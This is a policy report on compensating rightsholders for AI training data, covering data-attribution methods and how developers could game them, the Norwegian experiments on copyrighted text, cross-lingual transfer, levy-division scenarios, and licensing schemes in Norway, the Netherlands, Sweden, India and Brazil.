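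The two methods used on the audio ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed by a factor of about 1,000. Multiplying every artist's score by 1,000 wouldn't change their shares of a fixed fund. But for several artists, one method gave a positive score and the other a negative one, so whether they got paid at all would depend on which method was used. The image method in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) has a similar weakness, because it learns to rank training images quickly but may not preserve how much influence each one had.

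Zhang and colleagues also find that a company concerned only with profit would choose fixed fees, because royalties are riskier for musicians and the company would have to pay them extra to accept that risk. Someone else, such as a regulator or a collecting society, would have to require pay to depend on contribution.

### Copies, synthetic text and gaming

Duplicates are common on the web, and they affect the methods differently. Suppose the owner of the Spanish collection registers an identical copy under a second name. The leave-one-out value of both copies falls to zero, because the company could remove either one without losing anything. Under the Shapley value, the two copies together get 20.3 points, up from the 16.5 that Spanish had before. The extra 3.8 points come from the shares of English and Portuguese, although the model hasn't improved.

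A payment scheme could count identical texts only once, but its administrators would still have to decide whose they were. Many newspapers publish the same news agency reports. If a Kenyan agency writes a report and the software that removes duplicates keeps only a copy from an American website, the records may show no contribution from the Kenyan agency.

Owners could also add AI-generated material to their collections to increase their share, which Wang and colleagues mention as a problem for future research. Such material is already easy to produce in bulk. Zhang and colleagues cite a report by the music streaming service Deezer that 44 per cent of newly uploaded tracks were AI-generated.

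Developers can also train models on synthetic text. A company could have a model rewrite the tilapia article as twenty questions and answers, and train its next model on those. An attribution method would then trace the new model's advice about tilapia to the company's own questions and answers. The newspaper could be paid only if the company had recorded that they came from the article.

Tracing the article's contribution gets harder if a second company trains its model on the first company's chatbot answers. The article isn't in the second company's corpus, so measuring its contribution would require retraining the first model without it, generating all the answers again, and then retraining the second model on them. The two companies may be competitors in different countries, and the second may not know what the first trained on.

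A developer may even reduce authors' pay without hiding anything. Keating and colleagues trained a small model on 20 old books and treated 15 of them as belonging to authors who should be paid. At first these authors got 72 cents of every dollar. The researchers then trained the model further on those 15 books while making it partly unlearn the other five. The authors' share fell to 26 cents under TRAK, a popular attribution method, and to 60 cents under LoGra, another popular method.

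This happens because the methods measure how strongly each text would still change the model, and a text the model has already learned well would change it little. The model did get worse at predicting the next token in the authors' books. Its accuracy fell from 68 to 48 per cent, a drop that a real company would be reluctant to accept. But further training on the authors' books alone, with no unlearning, also cut their share under TRAK to 65 cents. Companies do this sort of training for ordinary reasons, so authors could lose money even if nobody meant to cheat them.

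### Who could do the measuring

Outsiders can't use most of these methods on a commercial model. OLMoTrace needs the whole training corpus, *MAGIC* needs a record of every training step, and In-Run Data Shapley has to be part of the training software. A government that wanted to base payments on attribution would therefore have to impose duties on companies before they started training. It would also have to decide whether to trust the company's calculations or give an independent auditor access to the data and the model.

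An auditor would prevent the crudest kinds of cheating, such as handing over a false list of sources. But in the experiment by Keating and colleagues, the auditor already had the authentic texts and the model that customers actually used, and the people who wrote those texts still lost most of their pay under TRAK.

### What is feasible for a document, a source and a large group

It is feasible to find exact matches for a single document in an open corpus, but not to set a price for it. Even an accurate score of a document's influence may be specific to one training run. When Lee and colleagues repeated their training with a different random seed, the new ranking of individual blocks of text had almost nothing in common with the old one. A Tanzanian blogger could reasonably object to a royalty that depended on the order in which a computer shuffled the training files. *Distilling Diffusion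 Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which proposes a faster method of attribution, warns that scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call finding the most influential training data a "fundamental open problem".

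For a source such as a newspaper archive or a record label, the simplest method may be to skip the estimates and retrain a small model without it, as Zhang and colleagues did for 22 artists. This can work if the source is large or unusual enough for the effect of removing it to stand out from random differences between training runs. Removing Wikipedia might have a visible effect, but removing a village newsletter in Fijian almost certainly wouldn't, at least on a general benchmark. Wang and colleagues expect their royalties to work best with a few owners, and accept that the shares of very small sources would be tiny and noisy.

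Measuring the value of large groups of training data is the most promising approach. Five language groups have 31 combinations, so training a small model on each combination at $10,000 per model would cost $310,000 for a full set of Shapley values. Results for large groups are also more stable. In the arithmetic experiments, the kinds of text that mattered most stayed much the same between runs, although the ranking of individual blocks changed. A company would still have to assume that shares measured on small models also hold for its largest one, which nobody has shown.

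The choice of exam could matter more than any of this. The parliamentary proceedings that had a negative value for an English medical abstract might be very valuable for questions asked in the languages they contain. An exam modelled on paying customers' questions would give more weight to languages spoken in rich countries, while one with the same number of questions in every language would give Fijian as much weight as English. A government negotiating over attribution should therefore address the choice of exam first.

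## What one language's data is worth

Researchers in Norway have trained language models with and without copyrighted Norwegian text to measure what that text adds. In late 2023, Norwegian publishers' organisations told the government they wanted compensation if developers trained language models on their material. The culture ministry asked the National Library to measure the effect before anyone designed a payment scheme. The library worked with two universities, and *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

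### The Norwegian experiment

The researchers built two corpora, mainly in Norwegian. The base corpus had 40.1 billion words from websites, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code, and older books and newspapers that anyone could use. The extended corpus had 82.1 billion words, including 18.1 billion from books and 9.1 billion from newspapers that publishers controlled.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each corpus for the same number of steps. It then tested both models on 28 tasks, such as correcting Norwegian grammar, summarising news and answering general knowledge questions. The base model's scores for nine skills added up to 414 and the extended model's to 442, which is 6.7 per cent more.

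Publishers can't take credit for all of that gain, because only 27 billion of the 42 billion words added to the extended corpus came from them. The rest was more web text, code and other free material, which the team added partly to keep the language proportions steady.

The researchers trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on one collection at a time to separate the effects of the different kinds of text.

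| Extra training on | Words in the collection | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | 440 | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | 441 | +6.5% |
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 billion | 436 | +5.2% |
| Books first written in Norwegian | 13.4 billion | 428 | +3.4% |
| All books | 18.1 billion | 427 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 billion | 410 | −1.1% |
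| Fiction | 5.3 billion | 408 | −1.4% |

Newspapers did best for their size, raising the score for Norwegian grammar and usage from 38 to 58. But the base model wasn't trained for 10,000 extra steps on its own corpus for comparison, so some of these gains may come from the additional training. The differences between the collections are more reliable, because each model got the same amount of extra training.

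A payment scheme based on this table would give novelists nothing, which seems unfair. Fiction made the model's writing more varied, but none of the 28 tasks asked it to write a story. Translated books also did badly, perhaps because many are novels. De la Rosa's team recommends new tests for creative writing and understanding plots.

The gains from different sources also can't simply be added together. Newspapers alone raised the total score by 26 points and books alone by 13, but together they raised it by only 22, probably because training on books left less time for training on newspapers. The Shapley value would give newspapers 80 per cent of the credit and books 20 per cent.

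### Why the gain almost disappeared

Developers rarely train a Norwegian model from scratch, so the researchers repeated the main experiment with Mistral 7B, an existing French-made model that had probably been trained mostly on English text. They trained one copy further on the base corpus and another on the extended corpus. The copies scored 480 and 483, a difference of 0.6 per cent.

De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. Mistral's model may already have had so much training that more text made little difference. In that case, publishers' text is worth little to a company with a good English model. Or the model may already have learned from material similar to the Norwegian books and newspapers. In that case, the publishers' text may have been helping it all along, and the experiment couldn't detect this. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right, because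 Mistral hasn't published its training data.

After seeing the results, some Norwegian rightsholders challenged the agreements that had let the team share models trained on their newspapers. The team removed about a billion words and trained replacement models. These performed about as well as the originals, even though newspapers had produced the largest gain relative to their size of any collection.

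Norwegian developers have since relied less on copyrighted text. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes a corpus from early 2025 that uses the openly licensed material left after the withdrawal. The copyrighted share of the corpus fell substantially over successive versions, and business partners supplied more data. The 2024 experiment is therefore better evidence of what publishers' text could add to a model built from scratch than of what Norwegian developers now need.

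A similar experiment on English text found even less effect. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every website that had opted out of AI crawling, which cut their corpus by 8 per cent (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*). A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 42.5 on general knowledge tests when trained with those sites and 42.8 when trained without them. When the researchers also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6.

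Removing a publisher's website doesn't remove all of its writing. Fan and colleagues looked for 50-token passages that also appeared on the New York Times website. They found them in 0.354 per cent of documents before removing the site and 0.267 per cent after, partly because other sites had republished the articles. Because these copies remain, a test that removes only the publisher's website undervalues the publisher.

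Specialist text was harder to replace. Text from medical sites that had opted out did improve the model's medical knowledge. Books can matter too. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models predicted text less well when their further training left out Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books. A publisher of Swahili medical textbooks might therefore have a better case for compensation than a general news site, particularly if nobody has copied the textbooks onto other websites.

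### How languages help one another

The Norwegian team added Swedish, Danish, Icelandic and English text to its corpora because it expected them to improve the model's Norwegian. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Norwegian, Swedish and Danish share many words and structures, and a model can learn some things, such as how to follow an argument, from text in any language.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) is the largest published study of how multilingual models improve with size and data. It reports 774 training experiments on the MADLAD-400 corpus, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters tested in 48 languages. It also measures transfer between languages and includes a table of how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others.

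To see how Spanish affects Portuguese, for example, they trained one model on Portuguese alone and another on equal amounts of both languages. They compared how much training each needed to reach the same error on Portuguese:

transfer score = (2d − b) / d

Here d is the number of tokens the Portuguese model used, set at 42 billion, and b is the total number the bilingual model needed to match it. Half of the bilingual model's tokens are Portuguese. If it needs 84 billion tokens, it has used as much Portuguese as the other model, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, adding Spanish has cut the Portuguese text it needs by a quarter, and the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, adding Spanish has hindered its learning of Portuguese, and the score is −0.5.

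The researchers measured only about 80 pairs of languages this way. They estimated the rest from how further training in one language changed a multilingual model's performance in the others. The estimates matched the measured pairs fairly well, but they are a weaker basis than direct measurements for deciding what anyone should be paid.

English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. Closely related languages also helped each other, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian. But most pairs slowed each other down in a model of 2 billion parameters, with an average score of −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. This effect was weaker in larger models.

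The benefit of training on another language often goes only one way. French and Spanish help each other about equally, but the scores for Chinese and Persian differ greatly by direction. Across all pairs, whether one language helps another is almost no guide to whether the second helps the first. Longpre and colleagues also find that English gains less from other languages than those languages gain from English.

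This matters for a payment scheme because data in one language can add to revenue in another language's market. If Spanish text makes a chatbot better at Portuguese, writers in Mexico have contributed to a product sold in Brazil. If most of a model's accounting ability comes from English text, English writers could claim part of what an accountant in Oslo pays to use it. Norwegian publishers who demand a share of all Norwegian sales would have to account for what text in other languages contributed to those sales.

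Training on English also weakens the bargaining position of a small language's speakers, because the company then needs less text in their language. *ATLAS* finds that a developer that quadruples the number of languages in a model, without making it worse at any of them, needs a model 1.4 times as large but 32 per cent less text in each language. A company can therefore use less Catalan text if it also trains on Spanish.

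Text in one language may help a model learn another even when the two aren't closely related. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) compared how well English and Russian text helped models learn Slavic languages such as Czech and Bulgarian. The two worked about equally well while they made up no more than half of the training data. Russian was slightly better when there was very little text in the other languages, and a mixture of English and Russian was best. Russian writers could claim some credit for the model's Bulgarian, but a developer that had to pay for Russian text could get much of the same benefit from English.

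### General value and local value

A language's data can improve a model for everybody or only for people who use that language. Foroutan and colleagues tested for a benefit to everybody by training models of 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages. Each model had the same 40 billion tokens of English, and the other languages shared 60 billion tokens. The model trained on 25 languages scored 50.1 on English tests and the one trained on 400 scored 49.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

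The added languages had little text, so they could hardly have changed the model much. When the researchers gave smaller languages more weight, the model's errors in English rose slightly as they added languages. An American customer would probably notice no difference if a company left out Fijian, and might even get a slightly better model.

Adding a language changes how a model handles English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages, including Ukrainian and Indonesian. In all 32 comparisons, adding the second language changed how the model related English concepts to one another more than changing the random starting point did. These changes aren't necessarily improvements, so the experiment doesn't show that Ukrainian data improved the product for English speakers.

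English tests would also miss knowledge that exists mainly in another language. If only Icelandic websites explain a local fishing regulation, training on Icelandic text could help a model answer an English-speaking fisherman who asks about it. Few people would ask, so this would hardly affect the model's average score or the company's revenue.

The local benefit is much larger. The Norwegian study shows what happened to Mistral 7B when it had further training on the base corpus:

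| Skill, tested mainly in Norwegian | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian grammar and usage | 31 | 50 |
| Summarising | 10 | 36 |
| Common sense | 36 | 48 |
| World knowledge | 59 | 53 |
| Reading comprehension | 57 | 52 |

The model became much better at writing Norwegian but slightly worse at answering general knowledge questions. It had already learned many facts from other languages but couldn't express them in good Norwegian. The base corpus was enough to teach it to do so, so the gain doesn't show that the company needed any particular publisher's content.

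Local value also depends on how much text a language already has. Longpre and colleagues fitted formulas to predict how a model's error falls as its data grows. With D tokens, the part of the error due to limited data is:

- e^5.51 / D^0.26 for a model trained only on Swahili;
- e^8.25 / D^0.41 for a model trained only on English.

MADLAD-400 has 770 million tokens of Swahili and 2.8 trillion of English. By these formulas, doubling the Swahili data would lower the error in Swahili by about 0.2, while adding another 770 million tokens of English would lower the error in English by about 0.000003. Each new Swahili token therefore lowers error in its own language, on average, more than 50,000 times as much as each new English token.

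The exact ratio isn't reliable, because the formulas extrapolate to far more English text than the researchers trained on. A developer can also get some of the benefit of new Swahili text by training again on the text it already has, though each repetition helps less. But the difference is so large that equal payment per token makes little sense if the aim is to pay for usefulness to speakers.

### Dividing a 1 per cent levy

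Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue had to pay 1 per cent of it, or $500 million, into a fund for training data. A language could easily have 0.01 per cent of the training tokens but 1 per cent of the users. Its share would be $50,000 if the fund paid by tokens and $5 million if it paid by users.

OpenAI is now about that size. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its recent sales would come to about $50 billion over a full year. Its actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that rate, $40 billion a year, the fund would have $400 million a year, and every payment in the table below would be a fifth smaller.

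| Language | By tokens | By internet users | By speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $190 million | $77 million | $71 million |
| Hindi | $540,000 | $21 million | $28 million |
| Swahili | $52,000 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Icelandic | $210,000 | $27,000 | $17,000 |

The token payments for English, Hindi and Swahili are based on Longpre's token counts and the 38 per cent share that Oepen and colleagues found for English in MADLAD-400. The payment for Icelandic is based on the language's 0.0415 per cent share of pages in a 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, since pages are the nearest substitute for tokens here.

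For English and Hindi, the shares of internet users and speakers come from OBDILCI (2025), which gives a margin of error of 20 per cent. The other figures are rough estimates based on the assumption that there are 50 million Swahili speakers, a third of them online, and 370,000 Icelandic speakers, nearly all online. An actual user rule should count the people who use the company's own products in each language, which could produce quite different shares.

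If payments were divided by number of speakers rather than number of tokens, Hindi would get about 50 times as much and Swahili about 45 times as much, while Icelandic would lose more than 90 per cent of its payment. Icelanders have written a great deal online for such a small population, so the token rule would pay 56 cents per Icelandic speaker and a tenth of a cent per Swahili speaker. The speaker rule would pay just under five cents per speaker of either language.

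The speaker rule seems fairer to people who had little chance to publish anything online. But it is harder to call the payment compensation, because it doesn't depend on whether the company used anyone's data. A language with a million speakers and no written text would receive about $47,000. The token rule pays for data the company used, but it mostly rewards languages whose speakers got computers and internet access early.

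A user rule comes closer to paying for local value, since it gives more money to languages in which people can use the product. But if a model handles Swahili so badly that people switch to English, Swahili would lose users and therefore money, even though new Swahili text could be especially useful. A fund meant to improve the service would need to count people who would like to use Swahili as well as those who already do.

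### Which countries would gain

Under the token rule, most of the money goes to countries where people publish in English. The table is based on MADLAD-400, which has relatively little English; with the FineWeb corpora's mix of languages, English would get $390 million. Longpre and colleagues note that only 8 per cent of the tokens Meta used to train its Llama 3 models were non-English. With that mixture, all other languages would share $40 million.

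The choice of statistic matters almost as much as the choice of rule. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports English on 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026, a share that would earn it about $250 million. On OBDILCI's estimates for the whole web, English would get $100 million, and Hindi would get nearly $19 million instead of $540,000.

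Countries other than the United States and Britain would also receive some of the money for English. If the fund divided the $190 million by the location of the websites' servers, using the shares from Dodge and colleagues' audit of an English corpus, the United States would get about $97 million and India about $6.5 million. India would then earn twelve times as much from English as from Hindi. This split is only a rough guide, but India should consider both languages when judging the token rule.

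Under the speaker rule, the United States would get much less. The world has 1.5 billion English speakers, including many who learned it as a second language. Americans are roughly a fifth of them, so the United States would get about $15 million of the English money. India, Nigeria and the Philippines would get a larger part of it. A Kenyan who speaks Swahili, English and Luo would count three times, which would help countries where people speak several languages.

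Russia would prefer to divide the levy by tokens, and China by speakers. MADLAD-400 has 705 billion tokens of Russian and 125 billion of Chinese, so dividing by tokens would give Russian about $48 million and Chinese about $8 million. Dividing by speakers would give Chinese $72 million, slightly more than English. An American government that had to approve the levy might well object to sending that much to either country.

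Tanzania and Kenya would gain if payments were based on the number of speakers, but they would have to share the $2.4 million with other countries where people speak Swahili. If recording and transcribing an hour of speech cost $50, a figure chosen for illustration, the money would pay for about 48,000 hours. Icelandic's $17,000 would pay for about 340 hours at that price, although Icelandic wages would probably make the work more expensive. Te Hiku Media trained its first Māori speech recogniser on a little more than 300 hours, so even small payments could be quite useful if they were spent on new data.

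All of these sums are based on a levy on worldwide revenue. The choice of revenue base also matters for India's proposed royalty. Suppose Iceland and Tanzania instead each charged 1 per cent of local sales. If 100,000 people in Iceland and 50,000 in Tanzania paid $240 a year for a chatbot, Iceland would collect $240,000 and Tanzania $120,000. Tanzania would collect less despite having well over a hundred times as many people, because a levy on local sales depends on how many people can afford a subscription.

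## Collective licences and national payment plans

A school in Bergen that copies two pages of a Kenyan novel would spend more on finding the novelist than the pages are worth. Norwegian schools therefore buy a collective licence, a single permission that covers almost everything they might copy. They buy it from a collecting society, which licenses works and collects money for many authors and publishers. Collecting societies have paid people for decades without tracing every copy, and several governments want AI companies to pay in a similar way.

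### How a collecting society divides money

Kopinor, Norway's society for written works and pictures, has 23 member organisations of authors and publishers. According to Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), the basic price in 2025 was 1.28 kroner per copied page, or about 13 US cents, but customers usually pay a fixed sum per pupil, student or employee. Kopinor took in 493.5 million kroner that year and spent about a tenth of it on running costs.

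When Kopinor knows which work somebody used, such as a poem in a state exam, it pays the rightsholder directly. For most copying, nobody records which works were used, so Kopinor surveys what schools and offices copy, sorts it into categories such as non-fiction, journalism and pictures, and pays the organisations that represent the people who make each kind. In 2025 the book publishers' association got 89.4 million kroner and the literary translators' association got 4 million. The organisations divide the money among their own members and other rightsholders in their field.

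The surveys also determine how much money goes abroad. Kopinor's *Beregningsdokument for Kopiering fra digitale kilder i forvaltning og næringsliv 2025* (2025) shows how an expected 26 million kroner for digital copying in government offices and businesses was divided. Kopinor allocated 79 per cent, or 20.54 million, to Norwegian material and 5.46 million to foreign material. It then set aside 1 per cent of the Norwegian part, 205,400 kroner, for rightsholders among the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia.

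A fixed share avoids the need to count Sámi pages, which might be too rare for a survey to measure reliably. An AI payment scheme could easily do the same. But the money goes to people who own rights in Sámi works, so a Sámi speaker who has never published anything gets none of it.

Dividing money by survey costs little, but it doesn't prevent disputes. In 2025 two rival writers' organisations had to ask a tribunal to decide how to split the money for adult fiction. But that money had already been collected, and nobody had to prove how much a particular novel had taught a particular pupil.

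Kopinor pays foreign authors through the collecting societies in their own countries. It sent 67.4 million kroner abroad in 2025 and received 8.3 million. These are some of the societies it dealt with:

| Society's country | Kopinor paid (kroner) | Kopinor received (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.6 million | 158,000 |
| Britain | 15.2 million | 565,000 |
| Denmark | 4.2 million | 5.5 million |
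| South Africa | 93,000 | 4,000 |
| India | 74,000 | 0 |

The American collecting society got about 200 times as much from Norway as it sent, because Norwegians copy a lot of English and few Americans copy Norwegian. Denmark, where people can read Norwegian fairly easily, sent more than it received. South Africa was the only African country whose society got anything. If a school in Bergen copies a Tanzanian novel, the novelist probably won't be paid unless she finds out about the copying and claims payment herself.

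### Licences for authors who never joined

A collecting society can normally license only the works of people who have authorised it. In the 1960s, the Nordic countries introduced the extended collective licence to get round this limit. If a society represents enough of the authors in a field, the law extends its agreements to authors who haven't joined, including foreign ones. Non-members have the same right to payment as members, and they can usually withdraw their works.

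Norway's National Library uses such a licence to put about 400,000 in-copyright books online for readers in Norway. Under Kopinor's *Bokhylla avtalen fra 2024* (2024), the library paid 24.5 million kroner in 2024, or about 61 kroner per book. Beyond what the law already allows the library to do, building an AI training corpus from the books requires a further agreement. A country can therefore put its literature online without offering it to AI developers, although a contract alone can't prevent crawlers from copying it.

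Whoever pays benefits from having one contract that covers nearly everything, but authors abroad are at a disadvantage because they are presumed to consent unless they object. A Swahili novelist might never learn that a Norwegian licence covered her book, let alone that she could withdraw it.

### Levies on copying at home

Even an extended licence can't cover people who copy music at home, because nobody knows who they are. In 1965 Germany began to charge the makers of recording equipment instead. Many countries now have private copying levies like this on phones, hard drives and other devices that store music or films. The manufacturer or importer pays a small sum per device and usually passes the cost on to buyers. Collecting societies then divide the money using sales figures, broadcast data and surveys.

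Authors who get money from a levy have a statutory remuneration right, which means they must be paid for the copying but can't forbid it. A levy is also imprecise, because someone who stores only their own photographs on a phone pays as much as someone who fills it with songs.

Some countries set aside part of their levy for cultural purposes. Austria's law sent half of its levy to social and cultural institutions for authors and performers. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this in 2013, provided that the institutions actually benefited those entitled to compensation and didn't discriminate among them. A levy on AI companies could work the same way, but as a percentage of revenue instead of a charge per device.

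### Norway's payment for newspapers

Norway has used a collective licence for AI training. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), signed in December 2025, lets the National Library train language models on Norwegian newspaper text that is at least a year old. The library pays 45 million kroner (about $4.5 million) for 2026, and the sum rises with inflation. Neither side can end the agreement by ordinary notice before 2028.

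Publishers can withdraw their papers from future training. Every three months, they can also send the library a list of articles to delete from the corpus, for example because of defamation. But models that the library has already trained and shared stay in circulation even if the agreement ends. The agreement doesn't cover photographs, magazines or the specialist press.

The library's earlier experiment used about nine billion words from newspapers. If the new corpus is about that size, the fee is half an øre per word per year, or 2.50 kroner (about 25 US cents) for a 500-word article. Per word, that is roughly ten times what the Ananse story earned when a $1 billion fund paid every token equally. A buyer that wants a particular collection can afford to pay more per word than a fund that has to cover the whole web.

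The agreement says the library's research "established the substantial value" of copyrighted text. That is a generous summary, since the gain almost disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral's existing model. But the library has other reasons to pay, including to get permission that publishers will not later challenge, after some objected to the use of their newspapers in 2024.

The money comes from Norwegian taxpayers. The library gives its models away, and the licence allows commercial use (National Library of Norway, 2026), so a bank in Oslo can build a product on one without paying the newspapers. The main limit is that nobody may use the models for a service whose primary purpose is to replace access to those newspapers. OpenAI and Google aren't parties to the agreement, so they owe nothing under it.

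The agreement is therefore no help in getting money from foreign companies. But most of the money paid under it stays in Norway, because it covers only publications that appear there. A foreign columnist in an Oslo paper would have the same rights as a Norwegian one. An American newspaper would get nothing, because the library isn't using its text under the agreement.

The licence would cover authors outside Kopinor's member organisations only if Norway's Industrial Property Office approved Kopinor for this use, which was still undecided when the parties signed. If the extended licence turns out not to cover the training, the library and Kopinor will split the cost of those authors' claims. Few AI companies would have agreed to this, but a public library may value certainty more than winning every legal point. Kopinor reported in 2026 that the two sides had also agreed on terms for books.

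### Revenue shares in the Netherlands and Sweden

The developers of the Dutch language model GPT-NL have promised publishers a share of its revenue. TNO, a public research organisation, is building the model with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which provides computing for Dutch universities. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) gives the starting budget as €13.5 million. In 2025 the association of commercial news publishers agreed to supply decades of archives, including those of national newspapers. Suppliers can join a Content Board and help run the project, a role few publishers have at an AI company.

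The publishers got no money in advance. All the suppliers will share half of the model's net licence revenue, according to *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), an analysis by Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge. Keller reports that it is unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will get any of this money.

The larger uncertainty is whether anyone will buy the model. GPT-NL's developers train only on text they have explicit permission to use, which rules out web crawls. They also chose to exclude Wikipedia. In a Dutch test of factual knowledge, the model scored barely better than random guessing. Keller compared it with Apertus, a smaller Swiss model whose developers used web text but removed sites that had opted out. Apertus did better on all four Dutch tests.

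Keller acknowledges that this wasn't a controlled experiment, and the two models differ in other ways. The scores also predate the final stage of training. TNO says GPT-NL is already better than some older models at tasks such as summarising, and in early 2026 TNO began testing it with public bodies before a wider release. But Keller's main point seems right. Half the revenue from a model hardly anyone uses is worth very little, whereas Norwegian publishers get their 45 million kroner even if nobody downloads the library's models.

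The Swedish music society STIM has offered AI companies a collective licence since September 2025. The licence lets companies train on STIM members' songs in return for fees and a share of revenue, and requires software that estimates which songs influenced an output. In the tests on musicians, such estimates were far too noisy to justify paying mainly by royalty, so STIM's members may be better off if most of the money comes as fixed fees.

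All of these licences are voluntary. A developer that thinks it can lawfully train for free has little reason to buy one, so several governments are considering laws that would make companies pay.

### India's plan for one compulsory licence

India has published the most detailed plan. An eight-member committee set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade released a working paper called *One Nation, One Licence, One Payment* in December 2025. It proposes changing copyright law so that developers can train on any work they can lawfully access. Authors could not refuse, but they would have a right to be paid.

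The money would pass through several hands:

1. A developer that sells an AI product pays a percentage of its worldwide revenue. A committee run by the government sets the rate and reviews it every three years.
2. A new nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), collects the money.
3. CRCAT passes it on to collecting societies, each responsible for one class of work, such as music.
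4. The societies divide it among everyone who has registered works with them, whether or not they are members.

Developers wouldn't pay until they had a commercial product, and courts could review the rates, according to the government announcement reproduced by TaxTMI. The licence would also cover past training, so a company already selling a chatbot would owe royalties for works it used before the law existed.

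The committee rejected allowing text and data mining for free because creators would go unpaid, and voluntary licensing because developers would have to make too many separate deals. The judge in ANI's case was worried about developers needing licences from multiple sources, and CRCAT would largely address this because a developer would need only one. But the judge also provisionally found that training on ANI's articles was fair dealing, which makes it harder to present the royalty as payment for something companies had no right to do.

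Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, had a member on the committee and dissented. It called compulsory royalties a "tax on innovation", according to a news report republished by LexisNexis. Nasscom wanted developers to be free to mine public web pages unless the owner had opted out in a form software can read. Under its proposal, owners of non-public material could reserve their rights in a contract, as BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* explains.

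The committee replied that small creators may lack the means to enforce an opt-out. This seems a good answer, because a Hindi poet can put a notice on her website, but she can't inspect a company's corpus to see whether the company obeyed it, or add a notice to the copies of her poems on other people's sites.

### Objections to the Indian plan

Basing the charge on worldwide revenue is hard to defend. If a company earns $50 billion a year, $500 million of it in India, a 1 per cent charge would come to $500 million. That is everything the company earns in India, and it might leave. The same rate on Indian sales would bring in only $5 million. The plan also couldn't work if every country copied it, because a hundred countries each taking 1 per cent of worldwide revenue would take all of it.

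*Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at an Indian law school, objects that worldwide revenue has no logical connection with the harm to rightsholders. Supporters could reply that everything a model was trained on contributes to its revenue everywhere, so an Indian novel contributes to sales in Canada too. That would be a reason to charge a small part of worldwide revenue, but it wouldn't explain why India should set the percentage without considering what other countries charge.

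The Centre also argues that the plan might miss the companies it was meant for, because a developer that copies works on servers abroad may not need an Indian licence. If OpenAI trains in Iowa and a start-up trains in Bengaluru, the start-up could have to pay while OpenAI doesn't. The plan doesn't exempt companies with low revenue, so the start-up would owe royalties even if it was losing money. India's parliament could cover developers that train abroad by requiring payment from any company that sells AI services in India, but this would look less like a copyright licence and more like a tax.

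Authors might not get much even if the companies paid. The Centre expects millions of people to register. If CRCAT received $500 million and ten million people registered, each would receive $50 on average before costs. The societies would also have to check who wrote each work and whether anyone else had registered it. Kopinor avoids much of this work by paying whole categories of authors through their organisations, but an Indian blogger may not belong to any organisation.

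*Policy Advisory* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a policy institute in Bengaluru, warns that the money may never reach creators. It cites a labour welfare fund with ₹5,200 crore (nearly $600 million) as an example of money that Indian welfare boards have collected but not paid out. It also objects that a state-mandated body would set the price instead of the market. The warning about unpaid money seems more serious, because no AI company is going to negotiate with a village newspaper in Odisha, so small creators don't have much of a market to lose.

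Creators with more bargaining power could do worse under the plan. A large publisher that might have sold its archive for millions would have to accept the official rate for anything that companies could lawfully access. Agrawal (2026), in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI*, argues that the proposal would harm the content owners it is meant to protect. The Centre expects some of them to respond by putting their work behind paywalls, which would also reduce public access.

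The proposal's treatment of past training is also odd. In future, a company would have to get its copies lawfully, but the Centre reads the proposal as licensing past training without that condition. On that reading, a company that trained on pirated books might owe only the ordinary royalty. American authors got $1.5 billion from Anthropic because of piracy, so Indian authors would be giving up the strongest kind of claim brought so far.

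Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) welcomes charging for commercial use instead of requiring permission to train, but criticises the plan for paying only rightsholders. An elder who knows a hundred Santali stories but has never published one would have nothing to register. In practice, neither would the volunteers who corrected Hindi Wikipedia's spelling.

The plan has since stalled, leaving India without a royalty rate or a law under which to charge one. The committee promised a second working paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had yet to prepare it.

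### Brazil's condition for foreign authors

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, a general law on AI, is further along, having passed the Senate in December 2024. Under the Senate's text, commercial developers must disclose which protected works they used and pay for them, and rightsholders can forbid the use of their works. The bill sets no percentage. Rightsholders would negotiate payment directly or through collecting societies, and the amount should take account of the developer's size and how far its product competes with the original works.

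Brazilian authors would thus keep the right to refuse, which Indian authors would lose. This helps a famous novelist or a large newspaper more than a blogger, who would still depend on someone else to negotiate. It also gives developers a reason to leave out works whose owners ask for too much.

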